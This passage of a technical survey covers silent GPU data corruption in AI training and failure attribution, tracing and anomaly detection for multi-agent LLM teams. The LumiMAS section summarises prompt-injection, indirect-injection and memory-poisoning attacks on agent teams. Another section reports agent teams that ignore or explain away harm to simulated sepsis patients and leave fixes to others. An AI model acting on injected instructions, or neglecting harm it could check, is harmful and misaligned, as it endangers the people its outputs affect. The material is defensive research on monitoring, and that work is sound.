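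Ma and colleagues studied the effects of silent corruption using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of it and 15 healthy ones. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation, so all the healthy machines produced exactly the same results. They then paired each unhealthy machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both at the same time, so any difference had to come from corruption.

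Because errors can build up, the researchers made the comparison in three ways:

- **After each block of calculations.** They compared the two machines' results and overwrote the unhealthy machine's with the healthy one's, so no error could carry over. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst, about 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on three others it was fewer than one in a billion.
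- **After each training step.** They overwrote only the weights. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the true gradient's size.
- **With no correction.** The loss curves on the unhealthy machines looked identical to the healthy one, but the weights drifted further and further apart.

One machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, when its weights began to drift too. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that corruption pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface largely determines how fast the paths separate.

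The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from unhealthy machines did about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one set of questions, the loss spiked on several machines. Most recovered, but on one machine the spike came near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong, compared with about 91 percent right for the healthy machine's model.

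The loss curve thus showed some severe damage but not the accumulating errors. Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty machine, so the effects were easier to see than in a large run, where a single machine supplies a small share of the gradient. However, the researchers suspect that longer training or larger models might have produced spikes in pre-training as well.

### Repeating the calculation

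In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. The faulty GPUs' error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy ones. Tests before deployment revealed only a quarter of the faults, and about 40 percent emerged around a year after deployment. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. Some runs had loss spikes at different steps and others had none. This suggested a hardware fault, because a software bug would normally recur at the same point.

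The researchers' system, SDCHunter, starts after someone notices a symptom such as a loss spike. It splits the cluster in half and has both halves repeat the same training steps on the same data. Each half computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the numbers that pass between sections of the model. Healthy halves produce identical hashes, so a mismatch narrows the fault to a small group of GPUs. If it's unclear which half is wrong, a third copy on spare machines identifies it. The training job can then resume without the suspect group, while engineers compare that group with a healthy one layer by layer to find the faulty GPU.

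Comparing machines' results to find a faulty one only works if healthy machines give exactly the same answer, down to the last bit. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. ByteDance therefore adds numbers in a fixed order during normal training too, and measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 percent.

SDCHunter has found 40 faulty GPUs. In a comparison on confirmed real cases, it detected every case, while standard hardware tools detected 30 percent and monitoring the loss and gradient detected 25 percent without ever identifying the faulty GPU. Because the comparison includes only confirmed cases, the number of faults that every method missed is unknown. When the researchers injected faults, SDCHunter detected 91 percent of them.

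A better single monitor can go surprisingly far, however. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe another ByteDance system, AEGIS, which mostly checks each GPU against itself. One check uses the fact that for two matrices A and B,

(AB)1 = A(B1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row. The right-hand side gives the same totals as the left without repeating the full multiplication. Ma and colleagues had found checksums like this unreliable. Lei and colleagues trace the difficulty to rounding errors, and reduce them by adding up more precise intermediate values inside the GPU.

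The other check adds even less overhead. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later in the same step. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results. This usually works because the faults are intermittent, but a GPU that made the same mistake twice would still pass the check.

Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 percent. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. A monitor can therefore detect much silent corruption locally if it checks the arithmetic and not just the hardware's status.

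AEGIS also compares checksum errors across GPUs that do equivalent work. The comparison produced 21 warnings, 11 of them from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six more came from one GPU that kept triggering warnings for a month but passed the available offline tests.

### Shared faults, uneven work and the cost of checking

If a cooling problem slowed all four machines in the example to 1.30 seconds, the median would also be 1.30 and none would stand out. Comparing with past speeds would reveal the slowdown but not its source. Similarly, if most copies of a calculation contain the same error, a majority vote will mark the correct copies as faulty. Different AI models that share errors pose a similar problem. With only two peers, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which one is at fault.

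Minder has trouble when a network switch restarts and takes 32 of about 600 machines offline, because the effects spread to the others in less than a second. The switch has its own monitor, which alerts the engineers directly, so in this case one well-placed monitor works better than comparing many machines.

Uneven work causes the opposite problem by making a healthy machine look faulty. D might need 1.30 seconds only because it received longer documents. The study that found slow workers in 42.5 percent of jobs attributed most of the trouble to causes such as unevenly divided work and pauses for clearing memory, not to faulty hardware. To deal with this, Wang's system compares only GPUs that hold the same part of the model and gives them identical inputs for a short test. Testing three inputs on one of 50 layers every 20 steps would add about 3/(20 × 50), or 0.3 percent, to the computation.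 Wang has so far tried the system only on 16 GPUs with artificial faults.

Repeating every calculation would avoid most of these problems with silent corruption, but it roughly doubles the work unless the repeats can run when GPUs would otherwise be idle. *SpareTrain* uses this idle time and reports an overhead of 3 to 14 percent on up to 32 GPUs. Detailed comparison is also slow. Zheng and colleagues found that hashing the output of every small program on the GPU added 684 percent to the running time, compared with about 4 percent for hashing only the data that GPUs exchange.

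Extra checking can hide a fault. Ma and colleagues found that one machine rarely made errors when they compared its results after every block, but made errors at every step when they compared them only once per step. The frequent pauses had reduced the load on the hardware. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two GPUs.

Ma and colleagues suggest a form of duplication that needs less hardware, in which one spare copy of the model repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step. In a run with 128 copies, the spare would add less than 1 percent to the hardware. But it would check each copy only once every 128 steps, so it could miss a fault that appears in short bursts.

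## Mistakes handed from one agent to the next

Engineers can find a faulty GPU by comparing it with others that do the same work. The agents in a team usually do different work, such as searching, calculating and writing, so engineers can't compare them in the same way. The agents also pass on their results as ordinary text, in which a false statement looks much like a true one.

### Three logs without an error

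Suppose a manufacturer asks a team of three agents how much heat a certain glue can withstand. The real limit is 80 °C.

| Agent | Instructions | Contents of its log | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Find leads for another agent to check | One search result, a forum post; the message "Holds at 120 °C" | Search succeeded, message sent |
| Analyst | Put the checked findings into a table | The researcher's message; the entry "Heat limit: 120 °C" | Table complete |
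| Writer | Write a report from the table | The table; the sentence "The glue is safe to use at 120 °C" | Report matches table |

The search tool returned very little, but the researcher agent only had to supply leads. The analyst agent treated the researcher's message as fact because the analyst's instructions described the findings as checked. The writer agent then confidently stated something false. Each agent followed its instructions, and no log contains an error.

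Count a run as failing if the report presents a claim as fact that nobody checked. The analyst's and writer's logs would be the same in a healthy run where the figure came from the glue maker's data sheet. The researcher's log would be the same in a healthy run where the analyst checked the lead and confirmed it. No single log can therefore establish the failure, and comparing the analyst's log with the writer's doesn't help, because the report matches the table. Comparing the researcher's log with the analyst's does expose it, since together they show that an unchecked forum post became a table entry. This is a relational failure. (Even all three logs can't reveal the real limit, because nobody looked it up.)

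A small change would make the failure visible in a single log. If the researcher had named its source in the message, the analyst's log would contain both the weak evidence and the instruction in which that evidence was described as checked. A final agent that looked up the data sheet would catch the mistake without reading any log.

Similar failures happen in real systems. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, reports that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which closely resembles the glue example, agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had supplied substantial evidence.

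Later checks don't always catch an earlier agent's mistake. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning team in which one agent mistook nightly prices for the cost of a two-night stay. The team checked the plan repeatedly and corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget, but the lodging total stayed wrong.

### The MAST study

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present MAST, a classification of the ways agent teams fail. Human experts read 150 traces and derived categories from what they saw, without a preset list. They refined the definitions until independent annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then applied the definitions to a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent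 teams. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77.

The last column below is a judgement based on the definitions, since the study didn't sort the failures by who could recognise them. It assumes that an agent's log includes its instructions and the messages it received.

| Group | Failure mode | Share (%) | Is one agent's log enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 | Usually |
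| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5 | Usually |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7 | Usually |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8 | Usually |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4 | Usually |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 | Usually |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 | Sometimes |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4 | Sometimes |
| | Withholding information | 0.85 | No |
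| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 | Sometimes |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2 | Usually |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2 | Sometimes |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2 | Sometimes |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1 | Sometimes |

Of these mistakes, withheld information is the only one that always takes two logs to recognise, one to show that an agent had the information and another to show that a second agent needed it. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell the supervising agent what form of username the login required, and the logins kept failing.

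On this reading, about 60 percent of the failures are of types that people can usually spot in one agent's log. They include the most common type of misalignment between agents, in which an agent acts against its own reasoning. For another 40 percent, whether one log is enough depends on the case. For example, a checking agent approved a chess program because its code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. Someone reading the agent's log can see which checks it ran, but also needs to know what the program was for to recognize the mistake.

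Explaining a failure more often requires several logs. If an agent fails to use a fact, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have received it and ignored it, or the software may have dropped it from the conversation history. These cases look alike in the final answer but need different fixes.

The shares may not hold for other kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from agents that shared a coordinator and workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some of the 14 modes disappear and new ones arise, such as an agent never discovering that another has a useful ability.

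### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means finding which component caused the whole system to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first dataset for testing whether language models can do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for one question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. People designed the other team, Magentic-One, whose 58 logs have up to 130 steps.

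The definition of a cause is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(i,t) be the run that would follow from correcting agent i's action at step t. The mistake (i, t) is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours in total judging what would have happened after each correction. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

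The researchers tried three ways of asking a model for the answer:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

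With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent at fault. It was right 53.5 percent of the time, averaged over both types of team and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. Going step by step was the best method for identifying the step where the mistake occurred, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time. Random guessing would find that step in about 12 percent of cases, and reading the whole log at once found it in only 8.7 percent. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of these steps.

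Accuracy has since risen considerably. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, used Claude Opus 5 and found the right agent in 71.2 percent of the short logs and the right step in 55.2 percent. On Magentic-One's logs, they found the right agent in 63.8 percent and the right step in 29.3 percent. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report step accuracy 4.4 points above the previous best on the short logs and 3.45 points above it on Magentic-One's.

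In *CoLFA* (November 2026), Luo, Ling and Fang published results for all 184 logs together. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, their method identified the right agent in 69.6 percent of cases and the right step in 46.2 percent. Unlike Bakish and colleagues' method, it had access to the correct answers.

Failures remain much harder to trace in longer logs. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps each. The best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested found the right step in 24.1 percent of them and the responsible role in 51.1 percent. The role score is only 10.8 percentage points higher than the 40.3 percent that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks. Luo and colleagues later tested their own method on the same failures with newer models, and it found the right step in at most 23.6 percent.

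Mistakes are harder to trace when they start further from the symptom. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can trace data problems to their origin, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88 percent when the cause was one link away to 67 percent when it was three. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, tended to trace the problem backwards but stop about one link short. In the glue example, that would mean stopping at the analyst instead of reaching the forum post.

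People also often disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA failure, they chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of comparisons, and in 38.1 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the final labels, but a score of 24 percent partly reflects uncertainty about which step is correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that allows for several perspectives on each failure.

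The choice of definition can also change who is to blame. Under Who&When's rule, the researcher is at fault in the glue example, because finding the data sheet at the start would have saved the run. LongRCA Bench assigns the fault to an instruction if it already contains the error and the agent merely carries it out, so the fault would lie in telling the analyst that the findings were checked. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the fault to an agent that missed an earlier mistake it was explicitly assigned to catch, so the analyst would be at fault if its job had included checking.

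### One model with the whole transcript

In the glue example, a file with all three logs contains the evidence, so in principle one capable model could find the mistake by reading it. But that file already combines several views. Someone has to record every agent's inputs and outputs, collect them and put them in order, which is the purpose of tracing standards. Finding the mistake then depends on how well the model can read the result.

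The comparisons of whole-log and step-by-step reading give a mixed answer. Each cell shows the percentage correct for whole-log reading first.

| Test | Source | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5 / 32.1 | 8.7 / 14.2 |
| Who&When, short logs, Opus 5 | Bakish and colleagues | 67.2 / 54.4 | 46.4 / 42.4 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One, Opus 5 | Bakish and colleagues | 50.0 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 25.9 |
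| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues | 62.2 / 60.9 | 28.1 / 16.7 |
| LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 26.2 / 22.2 | 7.6 / 5.3 |

GPT-4o had worse step accuracy when it read the whole log, but in most of the later tests whole-log reading was better on both measures. The exception is Magentic-One, where the gap in step accuracy is only two of 58 logs. The results from newer models therefore strengthen the case for a single reader, although a plain reading of the whole log still misses most of the decisive steps.

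Rearranging the same information can help a great deal. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing their text, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short logs from 20.6 to 48.4 percent. Opus 5 improved only from 46.4 to 48.8 percent, or three more logs out of 125, probably because it could already work out much of the structure itself. Opus 5 reached 55.2 percent when it could also navigate a map of which agents had reused which earlier results.

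Luo and colleagues trace the handoffs backwards from the final answer. They also link steps that contain the same distinctive number, name or quotation. In a longer log, for example, "120 °C" might link a report to a forum post. They then give the model the linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. Compared with giving GLM-5.3-Flash the full text and the same prompt, this raised step accuracy from 39.1 to 46.7 percent on Who&When and from 19.3 to 23.6 percent on LongRCA Bench.

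A transcript may also leave out what the reader needs. Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of its failures from outputs alone. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, instructions and tool records. When the inputs and team descriptions were removed, a model identified the faulty step in 17 percent of cases, down from 30 percent, and the responsible agent in 54 percent, down from 66 percent. Letting the model rerun the team from a suspected step gave it evidence that no log contains, but its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose only slightly, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

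Even a trace with full inputs can omit a model's private reasoning. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that this reasoning is unavailable for many proprietary models, so attribution covers only the observable part of a run.

However, some of the difficulty remains even with a single agent, because it is hard to find one bad step in a long record. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs, mostly by single agents. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 26.8 percent of software runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. Training can help, since Scout, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, did better than all six.

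Attribution tests also start from a run that is known to have failed, but a reader of the glue report would not know it was wrong. The six models in Rahman and colleagues' study were better at judging whether a run had failed than at locating the mistake, but each either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones.

The objection is therefore largely correct when a team of agents has one owner and complete records. The remaining problem is matching and searching those records. The objection fails when the agents have different owners and nobody holds the full transcript.

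### Agents that leave the checking to others

A team could also catch its own mistakes while it works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this often doesn't happen. It built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), which found that agents with safety training can still behave worse as a group.

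Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight modules. The programmers couldn't message one another, but everyone could read the shared files and run the code.

In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal, so the average cost would be at least

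(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to favour one goal over the other. With three of the five models, teams caught far fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Missing the safety goal by more also meant spending less, so a lower score isn't purely a mistake. But a single agent with the same model and goals usually made the safer choice.

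The researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams were also more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to help less when others are present.

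A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Accounting for testing reduced the gap to 0.184, adding noticing harm reduced it to 0.168, and adding attempts to fix the harm reduced it to 0.039. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Attempted fixes produced the largest drop, which suggests that failing to act on harm mattered more than failing to notice it, although the size of each drop depends on the order in which the behaviours are added.

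Unlike the failure in the glue example, this one was visible from a single vantage point. A module's own tests could pass while the complete program missed sepsis cases, but any agent could have run the complete program and seen the result. The team often didn't run it or didn't act on what it found.

Many plausible remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Reviews by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

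In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work, and made one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and authority to change any file. This brought teams' results back within the range of single agents' results on the sepsis task. Appointing a lead without the document worked for three of the five models. The document alone helped modestly but hardly affected testing or the discovery of harm, so it probably helped by making the agents more cautious in their own modules.

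The evidence for the explanation is weaker on the second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Combining the lead and the document again worked best, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

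The researchers also asked teams to write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Proposals from Opus 4.1 teams were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. All these experiments used Claude models, so it's unclear whether a safety lead would work as well in teams built on other models.

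## Recording and checking a whole team of agents

A company that owns every agent in a team can collect all their records. The usual method is distributed tracing, which software engineers developed for programs that run across many computers.

### How a trace fits together

A trace consists of spans. A span is one timed step, such as a model call, a tool call or one agent's whole turn. Each span has its own identifier, its trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, the step that caused it. The first span has no parent.

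These identifiers have to travel with the work. When one agent calls another, the tracing software does the following:

1. On the calling side, it adds the trace's identifier and the current span's identifier to the request, usually in a header with a standard format.
2. On the receiving side, it reads the header and opens a new span with the same trace identifier and the caller's span as parent.
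3. When a step ends, it sends the finished span to a shared store.
4. The store groups spans by trace identifier and uses the parent links to arrange them in a tree.

The glue task from the previous section might produce the trace below, with times in seconds. A real trace would also have a span for each model call, and its identifiers would be long random numbers.

| Span | Parent | Name | Time | Error |
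|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_workflow glue_report | 0–40 | No |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent researcher | 0–12 | No |
| 3 | 2 | execute_tool web_search | 3–5 | No |
| 4 | 1 | invoke_agent analyst | 12–22 | No |
| 5 | 1 | invoke_agent writer | 22–38 | No |

Suppose the software that starts the analyst drops the header. The analyst's side finds no trace identifier and starts a new trace. The store then has one trace with four spans and another with one, and neither contains an error. Anyone who looks up the report will find a ten-second gap where a forum post became a table entry. If the analyst calls other agents, their spans will end up in the wrong trace too.

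Some working systems have no shared identifier. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write their own log, so engineers have to join the logs to follow a request. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, has no distributed tracing. Developers there repeatedly fetch a log that holds only recent entries, and they get no alerts for unexpected behaviour. These gaps exist even though commercial tools such as LangSmith, AgentOps and Langfuse offer tracing.

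### A shared vocabulary

Spans from different agents are easier to compare if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies tracing software and publishes naming rules called semantic conventions. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call's name consists of the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines five types of span: one for creating an agent, two for calling one (remotely or inside the same program), one for running a workflow and one for using a tool.

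OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", so they may change. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, lists changes in five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. In May 2026, it found no public timetable for a stable version. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by August 21.

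To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tracing software follows version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions not to switch versions by default. One agent may therefore record its provider as "gen_ai.system" while another on the same team uses "gen_ai.provider.name". A search for only one of these names will miss agents that use the other, even though both agents follow the conventions.

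*$A^2E$* (2026) handles such differences with adapters that translate each framework's events into one vocabulary. A company that adopts a new framework can write another adapter without changing the rest of its monitoring. *AgentTrace* (2026) extends the vocabulary by placing spans for an agent's reasoning inside the spans for its actions.

### Blind spots between frameworks

An adapter can't translate an event that a framework never recorded. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list 193 threats to agent teams, and one of their nine categories covers timing and monitoring. They describe several kinds of gap:

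- Frameworks expose different events. Semantic Kernel can report how it routed a request between plugins, but a company that built its monitoring for LangChain may not collect this.
- Two agents may each log their own work while nothing records the instruction that passed between them.
- A log may show that the software sent a task to its final step but not why. The tests may have passed, or an earlier agent may have corrupted the data on which the choice depended.
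- One agent may validate a tool's output and a second may use it without checking whether it suits the new purpose. The dashboard shows only that validation took place.
- Clocks may disagree. If one machine's clock is three seconds fast and another's is two seconds slow, simultaneous events will appear five seconds apart.

Parent links help with the last problem because they show that span 2 caused span 3, whatever the clocks read. They don't show the order of spans 4 and 5, which have the same parent.

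The catalogue works better as a checklist than as evidence of how often these gaps occur. The researchers drafted the threats with generative AI and had a certified specialist review them, and many of the numbers are illustrative. In one example, nine agents improve by 5 percent and a tenth gets 95 percent worse, which the catalogue describes as an improvement on average, although the simple average is a 5 percent decline.

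The catalogue also has a constructed scenario of circular escalation among 45 customer-support agents. A version of it helps explain the difference between collecting evidence and detecting a failure.

### Two rules for reading a trace

A complete trace can contain all the evidence of a failure and still not reveal it, because someone has to define which relation between the records counts as a failure. In the glue trace, every span ended without an error. An automatic check would need a rule such as "every figure in the table must come from a step in which an agent verified it", and the spans would have to record which steps included verification.

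**A cycle in the handoffs.** Suppose the support team has general, technical and billing agents, with several of each. A customer asks for a refund. General agent 5 passes the case to a technical agent, who passes it to a billing agent, who passes it to general agent 11. Each agent followed its instructions, and each log ends with a successful handoff. The rule could be:

*Draw an arrow for every handoff of the same case. Raise an alarm if the arrows lead back to a role that has already handled the case and nobody has added new information since.*

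The cycle here appears only when the arrows connect roles. Arrows between spans never form a cycle, because every call opens a new span. Arrows between individual agents don't form one here either, because general agents 5 and 11 are different agents. The condition about new information prevents false alarms on healthy cycles, such as when a writer sends a draft to a reviewer and gets it back with comments.

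**A total over a shared budget.** Let c(s) be the cost of purchase s and B the budget. The rule is to raise an alarm if

Σ c(s) > B,

where the sum covers every purchase in the trace. For the two agents who each spend 55 from a shared budget of 100, the sum is 110. The rule must count only the purchases themselves. If an agent's span also records that agent's total, adding both would count the money twice.

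If one of the two agents lost the header, its span would be missing from the trace, the sum would be 55, and the check would wrongly pass. The rule therefore needs Bollig's third verdict, the question mark, for traces in which a recorded handoff has no matching span on the receiving side. Tracing software also usually sends a span only after the step has ended, so the alarm comes after the money has been spent. Reading totals from several running agents at different moments may give a sum that was never the true total, a problem that the theory of consistent snapshots addresses.

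A check at a single position could also catch either failure. For the budget, the counter on the shared account is enough. For the circular handoffs, each request could carry a list of the roles that had already handled the case, so the next agent could detect the loop from its own inbox and stop it. These checks take less work than searching traces and can catch a failure sooner. But a counter measures only what somebody decided in advance to count, whereas engineers can write a new rule after an incident and run it on old traces.

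### LumiMAS

Another option is to learn what healthy runs look like and flag unusual ones, so nobody has to write a rule for each failure. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer system that does this.

The logging layer records when the application and each agent start and finish, and every model call, tool call, and error. It also stores inputs, outputs, times, and token counts. The researchers used it with the CrewAI and LangGraph frameworks.

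The detection layer takes two kinds of data from these logs. The first consists of 35 numbers for each agent's turn:

- seven on timing, such as the longest pause between steps
- 14 on tools, model calls and tokens
- eight on the output and actions, such as the length of the answer and the number of repeated actions
- six on processing speed, the model version and the complexity of the input

The second kind is the text. A small language model converts each output into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.

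For each kind of data, a neural network called an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the sequence from the whole run, much as Minder's networks do with readings from machines. It is trained only on healthy runs, so it tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. LumiMAS calculates the average squared difference between the original sequence and the reconstruction, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A third autoencoder combines the compressed versions of both kinds of data.

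Each of the 35 numbers describes a single agent, so the view of the team comes from processing all the agents' turns as one sequence. A network could learn, for instance, that a long answer from the first agent normally gives the second more to read.

When the detector raises an alarm, the explanation layer uses two language-model agents. The first classifies the failure or dismisses the alarm as harmless. The second identifies the agent that introduced the problem and explains how it spread.

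### What LumiMAS caught

The researchers tested seven applications, each with three to five agents, including a trip planner and a tool for reading home inspection reports. They recorded over 2,000 healthy runs of each application for training. Each test set had 200 runs, half of which contained a failure.

Two of the failures, hallucination (invented information) and bias, were faults of the model. The rest were attacks. In direct prompt injection, the user's input contained malicious instructions. One version wasted computing power, another spread false information, and a third took effect only for an agent with a certain name. In indirect injection, a malicious web page kept sending an agent to further pages. In memory poisoning, someone had put false information into the team's document database.

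The main baseline was GPT-4o, which judged each agent's input and output separately. Each cell below gives the percentage of failing runs the method caught, then the percentage of healthy runs it wrongly flagged. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Failure or attack | LumiMAS, combined | LumiMAS, text only | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65 / 12 | 63 / 20 | 21 / 6 |
| Bias | 65 / 33 | 67 / 44 | 93 / 11 |
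| Direct injection (average of three) | 84 / 24 | 86 / 23 | 90 / 49 |
| Indirect injection | 94 / 6 | 91 / 9 | 97 / 87 |
| Memory poisoning | 61 / 65 | 71 / 28 | 89 / 30 |

Averaged over the seven scenarios, with each type of direct injection counted separately, the combined detector caught 76.8 percent of failures and flagged 26.7 percent of healthy runs. GPT-4o caught 81.5 percent but flagged 40.3 percent. Solomon and colleagues emphasise the combined detector, which they consider the most stable, but the text-only version did better than it on both measures, catching 78.8 percent of failures and flagging 24.5 percent of healthy runs.

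On memory poisoning, the combined detector did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of healthy runs than of poisoned ones. A variant that fed both kinds of data into one network from the start caught 82 percent of poisoned runs but also flagged 38 percent of healthy ones. LogBERT, an older method that considers only the order of events in a log, caught 97 percent of indirect injections and flagged 5 percent of healthy runs, because the attack changed that order. It was much weaker on most of the other attacks.

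LumiMAS's combined detector took 0.057 seconds per decision on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest language-model judge, and incurred no token fees.

However, the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, where far fewer than half of all runs fail. Suppose 100 runs in 10,000 do. At the average rates, the combined detector would catch about 77 of them and wrongly flag

0.267 × 9,900 ≈ 2,643

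healthy runs, so fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be real. The agent that classifies alarms reduced false ones by about 60 percent on average. That would leave about 1,057, and at best 7 percent of the alarms would be real. It also tended to label attacks as hallucinations, which could send staff looking for the wrong cause.

The researchers used labelled failures to choose the alarm threshold, but a company facing a new type of failure would have no labelled examples of it. Changes to the team can also cause more false alarms. Giving the trip planner's agents a weather tool raised the share of healthy runs flagged from 25 to 89 percent, though rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27 percent. Retraining the detector takes under five minutes on a GPU but requires a fresh set of healthy runs.

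It's unclear how much LumiMAS gains from viewing the whole team, because it differs from the judges in method as well as in what it observes. It also looks for unusual runs, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones. The glue report would probably have a normal length, cost and tone, so a detector of this kind could easily miss it. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that LumiMAS doesn't focus on failures to check results, which made up almost a quarter of the failures in the MAST study.

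### Traccia

Companies may also need traces as evidence for auditors and regulators. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance platform for this purpose. The platform builds on OpenTelemetry and passes identifiers between agents in the standard header.

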